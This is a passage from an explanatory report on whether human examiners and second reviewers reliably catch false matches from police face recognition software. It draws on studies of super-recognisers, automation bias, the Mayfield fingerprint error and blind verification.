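Some police forces now recruit super-recognisers. Towler and colleagues compared 37 of them with 16 forensic examiners on an international proficiency test, again with 20 pairs. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the forensic examiners averaged 0.91 and the super-recognisers 0.88, a difference too small to show that either group was more accurate. Ten algorithms averaged 0.88 and 106 novices averaged 0.76. Most of the novices were London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

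Forensic examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, about 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognisers took 1.1 hours in total. In another test, super-recognisers were very accurate after seeing two faces for two seconds. Forensic examiners did no better than students at that speed and outperformed them only when given 30 seconds.

Many of the super-recognisers' mistakes were also more dangerous, because they were confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The forensic examiners never made this error. They answered "inconclusive" nearly 10 per cent of the time, while super-recognisers almost never did. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) likewise found that super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident end of the scale.

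Seven super-recognisers also took the passport candidate-list test and got 76 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for the forensic examiners in 2015. With seven people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of this research used photographs that scientists had collected, but Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, used real police material. They invited the whole Berlin police force, nearly 18,000 officers, to take eight tests, and 270 completed them all. Three were standard laboratory tests, on which 68 of the officers qualified as super-recognisers. The other five used police images, and the incorrect options included people whom an algorithm had mistaken for the target.

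The 68 did better as a group on all five police tests, with the largest advantage on the hardest one. But some officers who hadn't qualified in the laboratory did very well on the police images, so a force that relied on standard tests would overlook some of its most able people. Ramon helped to develop the police test and advises the Berlin police, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the study. The study didn't compare these officers with forensic examiners.

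### What training adds

The evidence for short training courses is poor, so adding more of them may not fix the gaps in the NYPD's training. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses, most of them run by police, passport, border and security agencies, and tested four.

Two of the three courses were online and lasted an hour. Sixty students who took them improved no more than 30 who took a course on workplace safety. The third lasted half a day, and the researchers tested 204 staff at an Australian government agency before and after it. It didn't make them more accurate either, but 93 per cent thought it had.

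The fourth course lasted three days and taught 32 staff from a British police service to compare faces feature by feature, as forensic examiners do. They improved on a test with studio photographs but not on one made from casework, which paired good photographs such as mugshots with poorer images such as security camera stills. After the course they scored 72 per cent on the casework test, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Students who hadn't taken the course scored 71 per cent.

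Forensic examiners train for longer and work alongside experienced colleagues who tell them when they are wrong. They may also have had a talent for the work before they started. Towler and colleagues could not separate these explanations for the examiners' strong performance. If feedback is important, police examiners are at a disadvantage, because a unit may never learn that a lead was wrong.

### Poor pictures and the option to decline

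Most of these experiments may overstate how accurate examiners are in police work, because the images were better than those police often have. Edakoth and colleagues used sharp, evenly lit, front-facing photographs. The 2018 test used difficult pairs, but the people in them were facing a good camera. The still from the phone shop provides much less to compare. White and colleagues note that forensic examiners' advantage is clearest with good images, so it may shrink on the pictures where police most need help. The 72 per cent result on casework images is consistent with this, although those trainees were not experienced forensic examiners.

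Specialists can still outperform untrained people when part of the face is hidden. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) tested 61 forensic examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs of faces, with one face in each pair masked, and both groups outperformed the controls. A masked face differs from a blurred image, though, because the visible part may still be sharp.

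The other reply is that a real examiner may decline to decide. Participants in the passport experiment had to choose an answer within 18 seconds, so some of their errors were guesses that a careful professional would not have made. NYPD examiners can decline, and the forensic examiners on the proficiency test did so when the evidence was weak.

The second reply is more persuasive, but it depends on examiners using the option, and in the Woody Harrelson case they did not.

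At 26 minutes per comparison, carefully examining 50 candidates would take nearly 22 hours. Examiners in a busy unit therefore have to dismiss most faces quickly and study only a few, and forensic examiners' skill is most useful for those few.

### Who should compare the faces

Police forces should choose examiners by testing how well they match faces, rather than by job title or length of service. In the 2015 study, individual passport staff scored from 20 to 85 per cent on the same kind of list, and their years in the job did not predict their scores. A certificate from a short course isn't good evidence of skill either, and it may make a weak examiner more confident.

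The test should resemble the work, with real security camera images, lookalikes chosen by the force's own software from a gallery of realistic size, and plenty of lists that don't include the right person. It should count wrong identifications separately from missed ones, because someone can get a respectable overall score while naming too many innocent people. It should also allow "inconclusive" as an answer.

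Super-recognisers seem well suited to reducing a long list to a few faces, since they are fast and accurate. The decision to send a name to a detective is better left to people who work like forensic examiners, who have enough time to compare features and usually decline to judge when the picture is too poor. Someone good at both could do both jobs, but a force would need to test for each skill.

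## Automation bias in people who check software

An examiner who is good at comparing faces may still not compare them independently. When the examiner in the phone shop case first sees Cole's photograph, the software has already placed it third on a list of lookalikes, perhaps with a high score beside it. The second premise of the police defence is that examiners judge the faces for themselves. If the list influences them, they will catch fewer false matches than tests of their skill suggest. Edakoth and colleagues, for example, hid the algorithms' decisions from their volunteers, so their results show how people perform without that influence.

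### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself, can lead to two kinds of error. People may act on a wrong suggestion, as when an examiner accepts Cole because of his score. They may also miss something the machine did not flag. An examiner might skim past the right man because he is at rank 42, or never consider that he might not be on the list. His absence is easy to overlook in a police search because the list is usually full whether or not he is on it.

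Some definitions cover only the first kind of error. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. It traces the idea to aviation research.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief, is broader than automation bias because the belief can come from any source. A detective who suspects Cole because of an informant's tip may see him in the blurred still without any help from software. The two biases can also work together, if a high score convinces an examiner that Cole is the robber and the examiner then starts seeing similarities between Cole's jaw and the robber's.

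Tired examiners miss true matches as well as accept false ones, whereas automation bias makes examiners more likely to err by agreeing with the software.

Reasonable trust is hard to tell apart from automation bias, because an examiner who trusts a good tool and one who follows it blindly give the same answer whenever the tool is right. But the first examiner bases that trust on how reliable the tool is for the case at hand, and rejects its answer when the faces show that it is wrong.

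### How a label changes people's answers

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or a human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so any difference in their answers came from the label. The researchers excluded 33 people who made mistakes on pairs of well-known celebrities.

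| Label | Pairs of different people wrongly accepted | Pairs of the same person recognised | All answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the labels were right only half the time. But the important figure for someone like Cole is how often people accepted a stranger as a match, which was 25 per cent with a "same person" label and 17 per cent with a "different people" label, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

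The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with labels as without them. The labels instead changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before answering "same person". This counts against an earlier suggestion by the psychologists Fysh and Bindemann that labels distract people from the faces, since distraction should have made them worse at telling faces apart.

The labels had a modest effect, moving volunteers' ratings by an average of 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. The scale ran from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person. Howard and colleagues describe the shift in their summary as a full step, which is true only around the middle of the scale, where people were unsure. Even a small shift there can change "not sure" to a match.

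The effect could be larger in police work. These labels were no more accurate than chance, and the volunteers had no information about their accuracy. An examiner whose software is usually right has more reason to follow it. The effect could also be smaller, because the volunteers had no training and their mistakes could not lead to anyone's arrest.

The "same person" label increased errors here from 19 to 25. As a rough illustration, if it increased errors on Edakoth and colleagues' hardest lookalikes in the same proportion, untrained reviewers would accept about 28 per cent of those false matches instead of 21 per cent.

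Labels had almost exactly the same effect whether they were attributed to a human or a computer, even though more of the volunteers said they distrusted identifications by other people than by computers. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be deference to any earlier answer, which is also a problem for second reviewers. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, researchers told participants what a fictional super-recogniser had decided. This swayed participants who were good at recognising faces as much as it swayed the others. A police force that picks examiners for their talent may still need to protect them from the software's influence.

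That influence seems to grow when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that people moved further towards the algorithm's answer when masks covered part of the faces (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, 2022). A ceiling camera still in which a cap shades the forehead may have a similar effect.

But people also fail to correct errors that should be easy to spot. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023), a simulated system made mistakes only on the easiest face pairs, which people judge correctly more than 89 per cent of the time. Participants often left those mistakes uncorrected, and they also overruled many of the system's correct answers.

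### When deferring is the better policy

People should still take the software's answer into account. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 difficult pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

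The participants got 65 per cent of the pairs right on their own and 79 per cent after seeing the system's answers. Anyone who had copied the system would have scored 92 per cent, so by that measure the participants deferred too little. Similarly, in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people with more trust in automation were more accurate when they had its help.

But the system made six mistakes, and three of them were false matches, where it labeled two different people as the same person. Someone who always copied the system would get 72 of the 78 pairs right but accept all three false matches. A police reviewer is there to stop this kind of error, and one who always defers to the system will catch none of them, however accurate it is overall.

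An examiner also can't judge how far to trust the top face on a candidate list from the system's accuracy on test pairs alone, because that depends partly on how often the people in the pictures being searched are in the gallery.

Participants in Hua and colleagues' study did not always copy the system, but its mistakes still made them less accurate. On the six pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 per cent between their first and final answers when they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45 per cent when they had seen them for two or five seconds. In 138 of the 774 judgements on these pairs, participants changed a correct answer to the system's wrong one.

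Participants mostly switched to the system's answer when they were unsure of their own. Those who had been guessing switched 33 per cent of the time when the system was wrong and 30 per cent when it was right. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched 6.7 per cent of the time in both cases. Participants showed little sign of being able to tell when the system had made a mistake.

The experiment probably made the system's mistakes harder to correct than they would be in a police unit, because the faces disappeared before the system's answer came up and participants couldn't look at them again. The system made only six mistakes, so the figures for wrong advice are less certain than the rest.

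### Scores and criminal records on a candidate list

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested what happens when a candidate list includes information besides the faces. They recruited 149 American adults online and gave each two searches. Each search had a surveillance camera picture of a real suspect and three lookalikes the researchers had found on the internet. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the suspect, from 1 to 7, and then chose one candidate or none.

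In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Higher scores made the faces look more similar, with average ratings of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2, but had no effect on the final choice. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third picked each candidate.

In the other search, the researchers again assigned notes to the three candidates at random. One note said the man had convictions for similar crimes, another that he had been in prison when the crime took place, and the third that he had served in the US Coast Guard. The notes had a small effect on similarity ratings (3.5 for the man with convictions and 3.1 for the Coast Guard veteran) but a large effect on choices. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51 per cent picked the man with convictions, 26 per cent the man who had been in prison and 23 per cent the veteran.

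This second result is contextual bias, because the misleading information was about the candidate's past and not the software's assessment of his face. But examiners may see both kinds of information on the same screen. The result also casts doubt on how well a background check works when the person doing it also compares the faces. Being in prison at the time of the crime is an alibi, yet participants picked the prisoner slightly more often than the veteran. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed he had been in prison but not when.

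The study can't show that records are more dangerous than scores. The faces in the search with scores were all white, and those in the search with records were all Black. Most of the participants were white, and people find faces of other ethnic groups harder to compare. The candidate with the highest score also always came first, so his position could explain the effect on the ratings. Each search used only one suspect. Many participants also paid little attention, and only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

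As far as the researchers knew, none of the candidates was the suspect, but 74 per cent of participants picked someone in the search with scores and 57 per cent did in the search with records.

### Fingerprint examiners and doctors

The face experiments so far used untrained people, and professionals could reasonably be expected to resist automation bias better. One of the best tests of this comes from fingerprinting, where software also searches a database and returns a ranked list. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were being studied. Most lists lacked the matching print. In the others, the researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

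In the first experiment, the examiners made only 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons. As many as 37 of these may have been slips, such as a double click, because the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match. The false identifications clustered in the first two places of the list, whether or not the possible slips were counted. Some occurred even when the right print was further down the same list.

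The examiners also spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top of the list. When they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it if it was lower on the list. This is the second form of automation bias, overlooking what the machine did not highlight. The scores influenced the examiners less than the ranks did.

Part of the clustering may be due to similarity rather than bias. The highest-ranked wrong prints tend to look most like the crime-scene mark, so they would attract more errors even if examiners ignored rank. The difference in viewing time is stronger evidence of bias, because the researchers compared the same print in different positions.

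Doctors have shown much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

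Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare results with correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a useful medical product should be.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. They made accurate diagnoses much more often when the AI's advice was correct, but did significantly worse with wrong advice than with none. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong advice, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

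The second premise is therefore half right. Reviewers often overrule the software, even when it is correct, but it still influences their judgments, which is a particular problem when the software is wrong. It remains uncertain how strong this influence is on police face examiners, because none of these experiments tested them on their own cases.

### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

The most obvious remedy is to remove the score. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* describes an experiment modelled on the Italian police's system, which returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. The researchers divided 180 untrained people into nine groups of 20. Some saw the percentages, some saw them but were told to ignore them, and some did not see them.

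Hiding the percentages made no significant difference to accuracy, though it may have helped when people viewed candidates one at a time. Viewing them that way, on lists without the right person, people wrongly picked someone 24 per cent of the time without percentages and 44 per cent with them. When the candidates were in a grid, the figures were 31 and 30 per cent. Groups of 20 are too small to establish whether the difference in one-at-a-time viewing is real.

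Hiding scores may also do little to reduce bias if the faces stay in ranked order, because an examiner who knows how the software works can infer that the first face has the highest score. Dror and Wertheim found that ranks mattered more than scores, which is consistent with this.

Shuffling the list removes the information in the ranks, but it may also lead examiners to miss more true matches. They missed more on reordered lists in Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, though reordering made no clear difference in the third. The examiners didn't know the lists had been reordered, so they had no reason to stop favouring the top, and false identifications still clustered there. The reordering in the second experiment also gave the true match a lower score on average, which may have contributed to the misses.

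Examiners who knew the order was random might look at every candidate more evenly, but this would take time. With 200 faces on a list, they would lose the main benefit of ranking, which is that the right person is usually near the top. A police unit could instead use the ranked list to find a handful of plausible candidates, then shuffle those and remove their scores before someone else compares them carefully.

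The layout of the list may also matter. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, as some police forces do with eyewitnesses, so that examiners don't just choose the closest match. But in the Italian experiment, when the right person wasn't on the list, people wrongly picked someone 40 per cent of the time if they saw the faces one at a time and 28 per cent of the time if they saw them in a grid. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it doesn't support the idea that a method designed for witnesses' memories will also help people compare photographs.

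### Judging first, and warnings

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment did this for every pair and still changed correct answers to wrong ones, so this alone does not prevent such errors. No group saw the system's answer from the start, so the experiment can't show whether judging first made them less common.

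Stewart and Kukucka suggest that examiners write down their decision before the software reveals its scores, and document any change they make afterwards. A supervisor could then see from the record that an examiner had rejected Cole until the score appeared. In a face search, though, the examiner can never judge entirely before the software does, because it has already chosen the faces. A unit can only delay showing the scores and ranks.

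Warnings have worked poorly. Fysh and Bindemann told people to ignore labels that were correct for 60 per cent of pairs and wrong for 20 per cent, but according to Hua and colleagues, the participants followed them anyway. In the Italian experiment, telling people to disregard the percentages did not significantly improve accuracy, although it raised the average number of side-by-side comparisons from 27 to 47 among those who saw faces one at a time.

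Explaining the machine's reasoning isn't a dependable fix either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

There is a better case for keeping criminal records from the person comparing the faces, because the records swayed Stewart and Kukucka's participants and aren't needed for the comparison. A colleague can check separately for anything that rules a candidate out.

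## Second reviewers and the need for independent judgement

If the examiner in the phone shop case wrongly picks Cole, a colleague can still reject him. The third premise of the police defence is that a second reviewer catches false matches that the first missed. Whether this happens depends partly on the second reviewer's skill and partly on how often the two reviewers make the same mistakes.

### When two reviewers miss the same faces

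Two reviewers' errors are statistically independent if one reviewer accepting a false match does not change the probability that the other will accept it too. If each reviewer, working alone, accepts a share m of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept m² of them. With m = 0.3, both accept 9 out of 100 false matches.

If the reviewers tend to miss the same faces, the share that both miss is

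m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faces. To see where the formula comes from, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The scores have an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the share of faces both reviewers miss minus m². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

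| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both reviewers, out of 100 false matches | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 70% |
| 0.1 | about 11 | 63% |
| 0.5 | about 20 | 35% |
| 1 | 30 | 0% |

If two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer who rejects 70 per cent of false matches when working alone catches only 35 per cent of those a colleague has already accepted. A police force that tested its examiners one at a time would not notice this drop.

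Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because they look at the same poor image and the same lookalike. Suppose reviewers miss 10 per cent of the false matches that are easy to spot and 50 per cent of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each reviewer misses 30 per cent overall, but two reviewers working separately would both miss 13 out of 100 false matches, rather than the 9 expected if their errors were independent.

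Differences between reviewers can help catch errors. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute fingerprint examiners' different conclusions about the same prints partly to the images and partly to the examiners' own unstated thresholds for how much evidence they need. A second reviewer with a stricter threshold than the first will catch some errors that a more lenient one would let through.

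The review procedure can also increase the correlation. A colleague who hears that the first examiner chose Cole has in effect seen a "same person" label, like the ones that swayed the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment. If both also see Cole near the top of the candidate list, his rank may influence them in the same direction.

In blind review, a second examiner makes a judgement without knowing what the first examiner or the software concluded. A police unit can do this by withholding the first examiner's answer and Cole's rank in the software's results, though Cole will look no less like the robber. The alternative is to show the second examiner the first one's conclusion and ask whether it is right. The NYPD's peer review appears to work this way, since the second examiner knows that the first has picked someone out.

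### The Mayfield fingerprint

The best-documented failure of this kind of review happened in fingerprinting. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. The FBI searched its database, and the software returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

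An FBI examiner concluded that the print on the bag was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, an independent expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. The same week, the Spanish police identified it as belonging to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

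The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in 2006 that Daoud's prints were not in the database. As in the phone shop case, the software had therefore returned the most similar prints it could find for someone who wasn't there. As many as ten features of Mayfield's print were arranged much like those in the Madrid print, which the investigators considered extremely unusual for two different people.

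That resemblance then led the examiners to find features in the blurry parts of the Madrid print that matched Mayfield's but weren't really there. The first examiner had marked seven details before the search, and changed his interpretation of five of them after seeing Mayfield's print. The FBI eventually cited 15 matching points in court papers, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that five of them did not correspond to anything on Daoud's finger. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, and the examiners explained this as a separate touch, possibly by another person.

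The FBI later asked a panel of outside experts to review the error. Several of them blamed the way the laboratory verified matches. The second examiner knew that a colleague had already made an identification, and the panel criticised the fact that "to disagree was not an expected response". The head of the unit told investigators that his respect for the two examiners had biased his own review. The rules didn't require him to do a full examination himself, and he hadn't done one.

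All the FBI examiners the investigators interviewed said it was extremely unusual for a second examiner to decline to verify a match. The head of the unit had not had to settle any such dispute since taking the job in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The investigators note that this could mean the first examiners were very careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that the check was doing little to filter out errors.

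Even so, the investigators did not find enough evidence that the procedure caused the error. The second examiner was an experienced contractor who didn't depend on the first for work or promotion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a digital copy. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. The investigators gave weight to the same mistake by the court's expert, who faced no pressure from FBI colleagues. *More Than Zero* (Cole, 2005) reports that this expert called the comparison "quite difficult" but still testified that the print was Mayfield's.

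The expert's mistake suggests that workplace pressure was not needed to produce the error, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Although he was independent of the laboratory, the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification, so he knew what the FBI had concluded. His error is equally consistent with that knowledge having influenced him and with the prints being so alike that a blind reviewer would have failed too. It is unclear from the case which mattered more, because nobody gave the prints to an examiner who didn't know the FBI's conclusion.

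The Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. The FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, and did not ask a fresh examiner to check the match. By then the FBI laboratory also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

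### What blind verification would have caught

The Mayfield case led the FBI to support a large test of fingerprint examiners. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people to find difficult pairs from different people, so the test included the kind of lookalikes that software produces.

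The examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, or about 0.1 per cent. No two examiners made the same error. In one case, one of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 correctly said that the prints came from different people. The researchers concluded that blind verification would probably have detected all six errors.

Examiners made the opposite mistake, ruling out the right person, much more often, and these errors did tend to fall on the same pairs. On average, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 per cent of the matching pairs they saw. If the errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the right person in about 0.3 per cent of cases. Ulery and colleagues estimated that the real figure was 0.85 per cent, because some pairs were much more misleading than others.

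The formula above gives a correlation of only about 0.11 for these figures, yet shared errors were about three times as common as independence would predict. When errors are rare, m² is tiny, so the correlation term makes up most of the total even if the correlation is weak. A police force that multiplies two low error rates could therefore badly underestimate how many errors get past both reviewers. Blind verification would still have caught most of the wrong exclusions.

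Later results are similar. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested examiners after seven months and found that they repeated none of four false matches but 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a test of 156 examiners that used lookalike prints from the FBI's current, more powerful search system. The examiners declared false matches in 0.2 per cent of comparisons of prints from different people, and one person made most of these errors. Again, no two examiners made the same false match, but different examiners reproduced 15 per cent of the wrong exclusions.

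This is the best evidence for the third premise, but it applies to second reviewers who don't know the first reviewer's answer. It also doesn't rule out another Mayfield case, because a test with a few hundred pairs may not include a resemblance that turns up once in many thousands of searches.

Faces are also likely to produce more shared errors than fingerprints. The fingerprint examiners made so few false matches that many may have been individual lapses, which a second person is unlikely to repeat. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers accepted 21 per cent of the hardest lookalikes. Errors that common are less likely to be lapses and more likely to come from faces that fool many people. Some of the fingerprint errors may also have come from the prints themselves, since four of the five crime-scene prints that led to false matches came from the same difficult metal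 surface.

### Reviewers who know the first answer

One test of reviewers who knew the first answer had more encouraging results. The *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* tested the standard fingerprint procedure, in which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. Examiners received another participant's identification and could agree, disagree or call it inconclusive. They confirmed none of 15 wrong identifications. Another group, who also saw that someone had supposedly verified the match already, confirmed three of 85 wrong identifications.

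But most of the errors in the study were probably easy to spot. Of the 42 wrong identifications that examiners made in its first two phases, 35 appeared to be clerical, such as writing down the left index finger instead of the right. Checking a colleague's conclusion is a good way to catch such slips. It is harder to catch an error like the one in Mayfield's case, where the prints look alike and the first examiner has already explained away the differences.

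The study also gives a reason for using a second person instead of asking the first to look again. Some examiners unknowingly received their own wrong identifications to verify, and they confirmed five of 16.

Knowing the earlier answer may make some experts more cautious. In one experiment, novices tended to follow an internationally recognised expert's wrong suggestions, but fingerprint specialists who saw the expert's conclusions gave fewer firm answers and made fewer errors than specialists who did not. Similarly, examiners in the Miami-Dade study confirmed 94 per cent of correct identifications when they saw one earlier conclusion but only 73 per cent when they saw two, though the two groups looked at different prints.

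Caution is welcome when the match is false, but here too the reviewers' answers may have depended on something other than the prints. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints that they had matched themselves in casework in 2000. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, the researchers told them these were the prints from the Mayfield error, which implied that they didn't match. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample is very small, but those four were contradicting their own earlier judgement of the same prints.

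### Two people at one screen

Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Across four experiments, pairs who decided together were more accurate than people working alone, usually because the pair did as well as its better member. On a difficult test, however, pairs scored higher than either member did alone. Some of the weaker participants also did better afterwards when they worked alone again.

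Discussion may add little. Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom of the Social versus Non-Social Crowd in Face Identification*, compared pairs who discussed their answers with pairs who never met, whose separate ratings the researchers averaged. Both kinds of pair did better than individuals, and neither did better than the other. This fits the 2018 results from Phillips and colleagues, who also averaged separate ratings. A police unit could therefore benefit from a second opinion without letting the examiners influence each other, at least until they have written down their answers.

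However, none of these pairs had to resist a suggestion from software. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with colleagues, tested that in aviation, where two-person crews are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), students carried out simulated flight tasks, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid. The aid sometimes missed an event that the other instruments showed, and sometimes recommended an action that they contradicted. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss the event and to follow the bad recommendation. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad recommendations, but not less likely to miss events.

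Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, found that automation bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots, and that neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automated information reduced it. In one event, a warning message wrongly indicated an engine fire, and some crew members later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. The Mayfield examiners made a similar mistake when they found details in the Madrid print that existed only in Mayfield's.

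These experiments apply most directly to examiners who look at a candidate list together, because crew members saw the same displays at the same time and each could assume the other was checking. A second face examiner who works alone has no partner to rely on during the comparison and has more time than a pilot dealing with an engine warning. The results show that adding a person is not enough to remove the software's influence, but they don't show that separate review fails.

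### Breast screening with one reader or two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because each finds some cancers the other misses. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

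In earlier results, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The latest results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover the cancers that screening missed. Between screening rounds, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. This established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent with double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

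For most mammograms in the trial, one radiologist with good software did at least as well as two without it, which undermines the idea that two human readers are always safer than one. The second radiologist's time was better spent on the cases most likely to matter. A police unit could likewise review blurred pictures and close lookalikes more than clear cases.

But the software in the trial assessed mammograms it had played no part in selecting, so it could provide an independent check. Face recognition software can't do that for Cole, because it put him on the list. Another company's software might give a different result, but it could also rate the two men as similar, especially if the picture is poor.

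Errors also have different consequences. Screening is designed mainly to avoid missing cancers, and a woman who gets a false alarm has further tests that usually show she is healthy. The police defence concerns false alarms. No test like a biopsy can establish whether Cole is the man in the still, and police may arrest him as part of checking the match. The trial found more cancers, but that doesn't show that one examiner with software would reject as many false matches as two examiners.

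### How a face unit could review matches blind

A review isn't blind if second examiners see only proposed matches, even if the first examiner's name or notes are hidden. When Cole's photograph arrived, the second examiner would know that someone had accepted him as a match. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in cases where the first examiner reached a conclusion other than a match.

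The FBI laboratory adopted a version of this after the Mayfield case. Realistic decoy cases took too long to make, so it used real ones. When a case depends on a single print, a second examiner checks it blind, whether the first declared a match, ruled the person out or found the evidence inconclusive. A supervisor chooses this examiner from another team, and the examiner receives unmarked photographs instead of seeing the search software's screen. In interviews, examiners said they couldn't guess the first conclusion and now felt free to disagree. All of them had been involved in at least a few disagreements.

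A face unit could do much the same. For every proposed match, it could also send the second examiner a pair that the first examiner rejected in another search. The rejected candidates should be close lookalikes, or the second examiner could guess which pairs were the proposed matches.

The workload seems manageable. The NYPD reported 2,510 possible matches in 2019, so adding one rejected pair for each would mean 5,020 blind comparisons a year. Forensic examiners averaged 26 minutes per comparison on the proficiency test described earlier. At that rate, the work would take about 2,200 hours, somewhat more than one full-time examiner works in a year. The actual number of comparisons would be higher, because the published total leaves out matches that reviewers refused.

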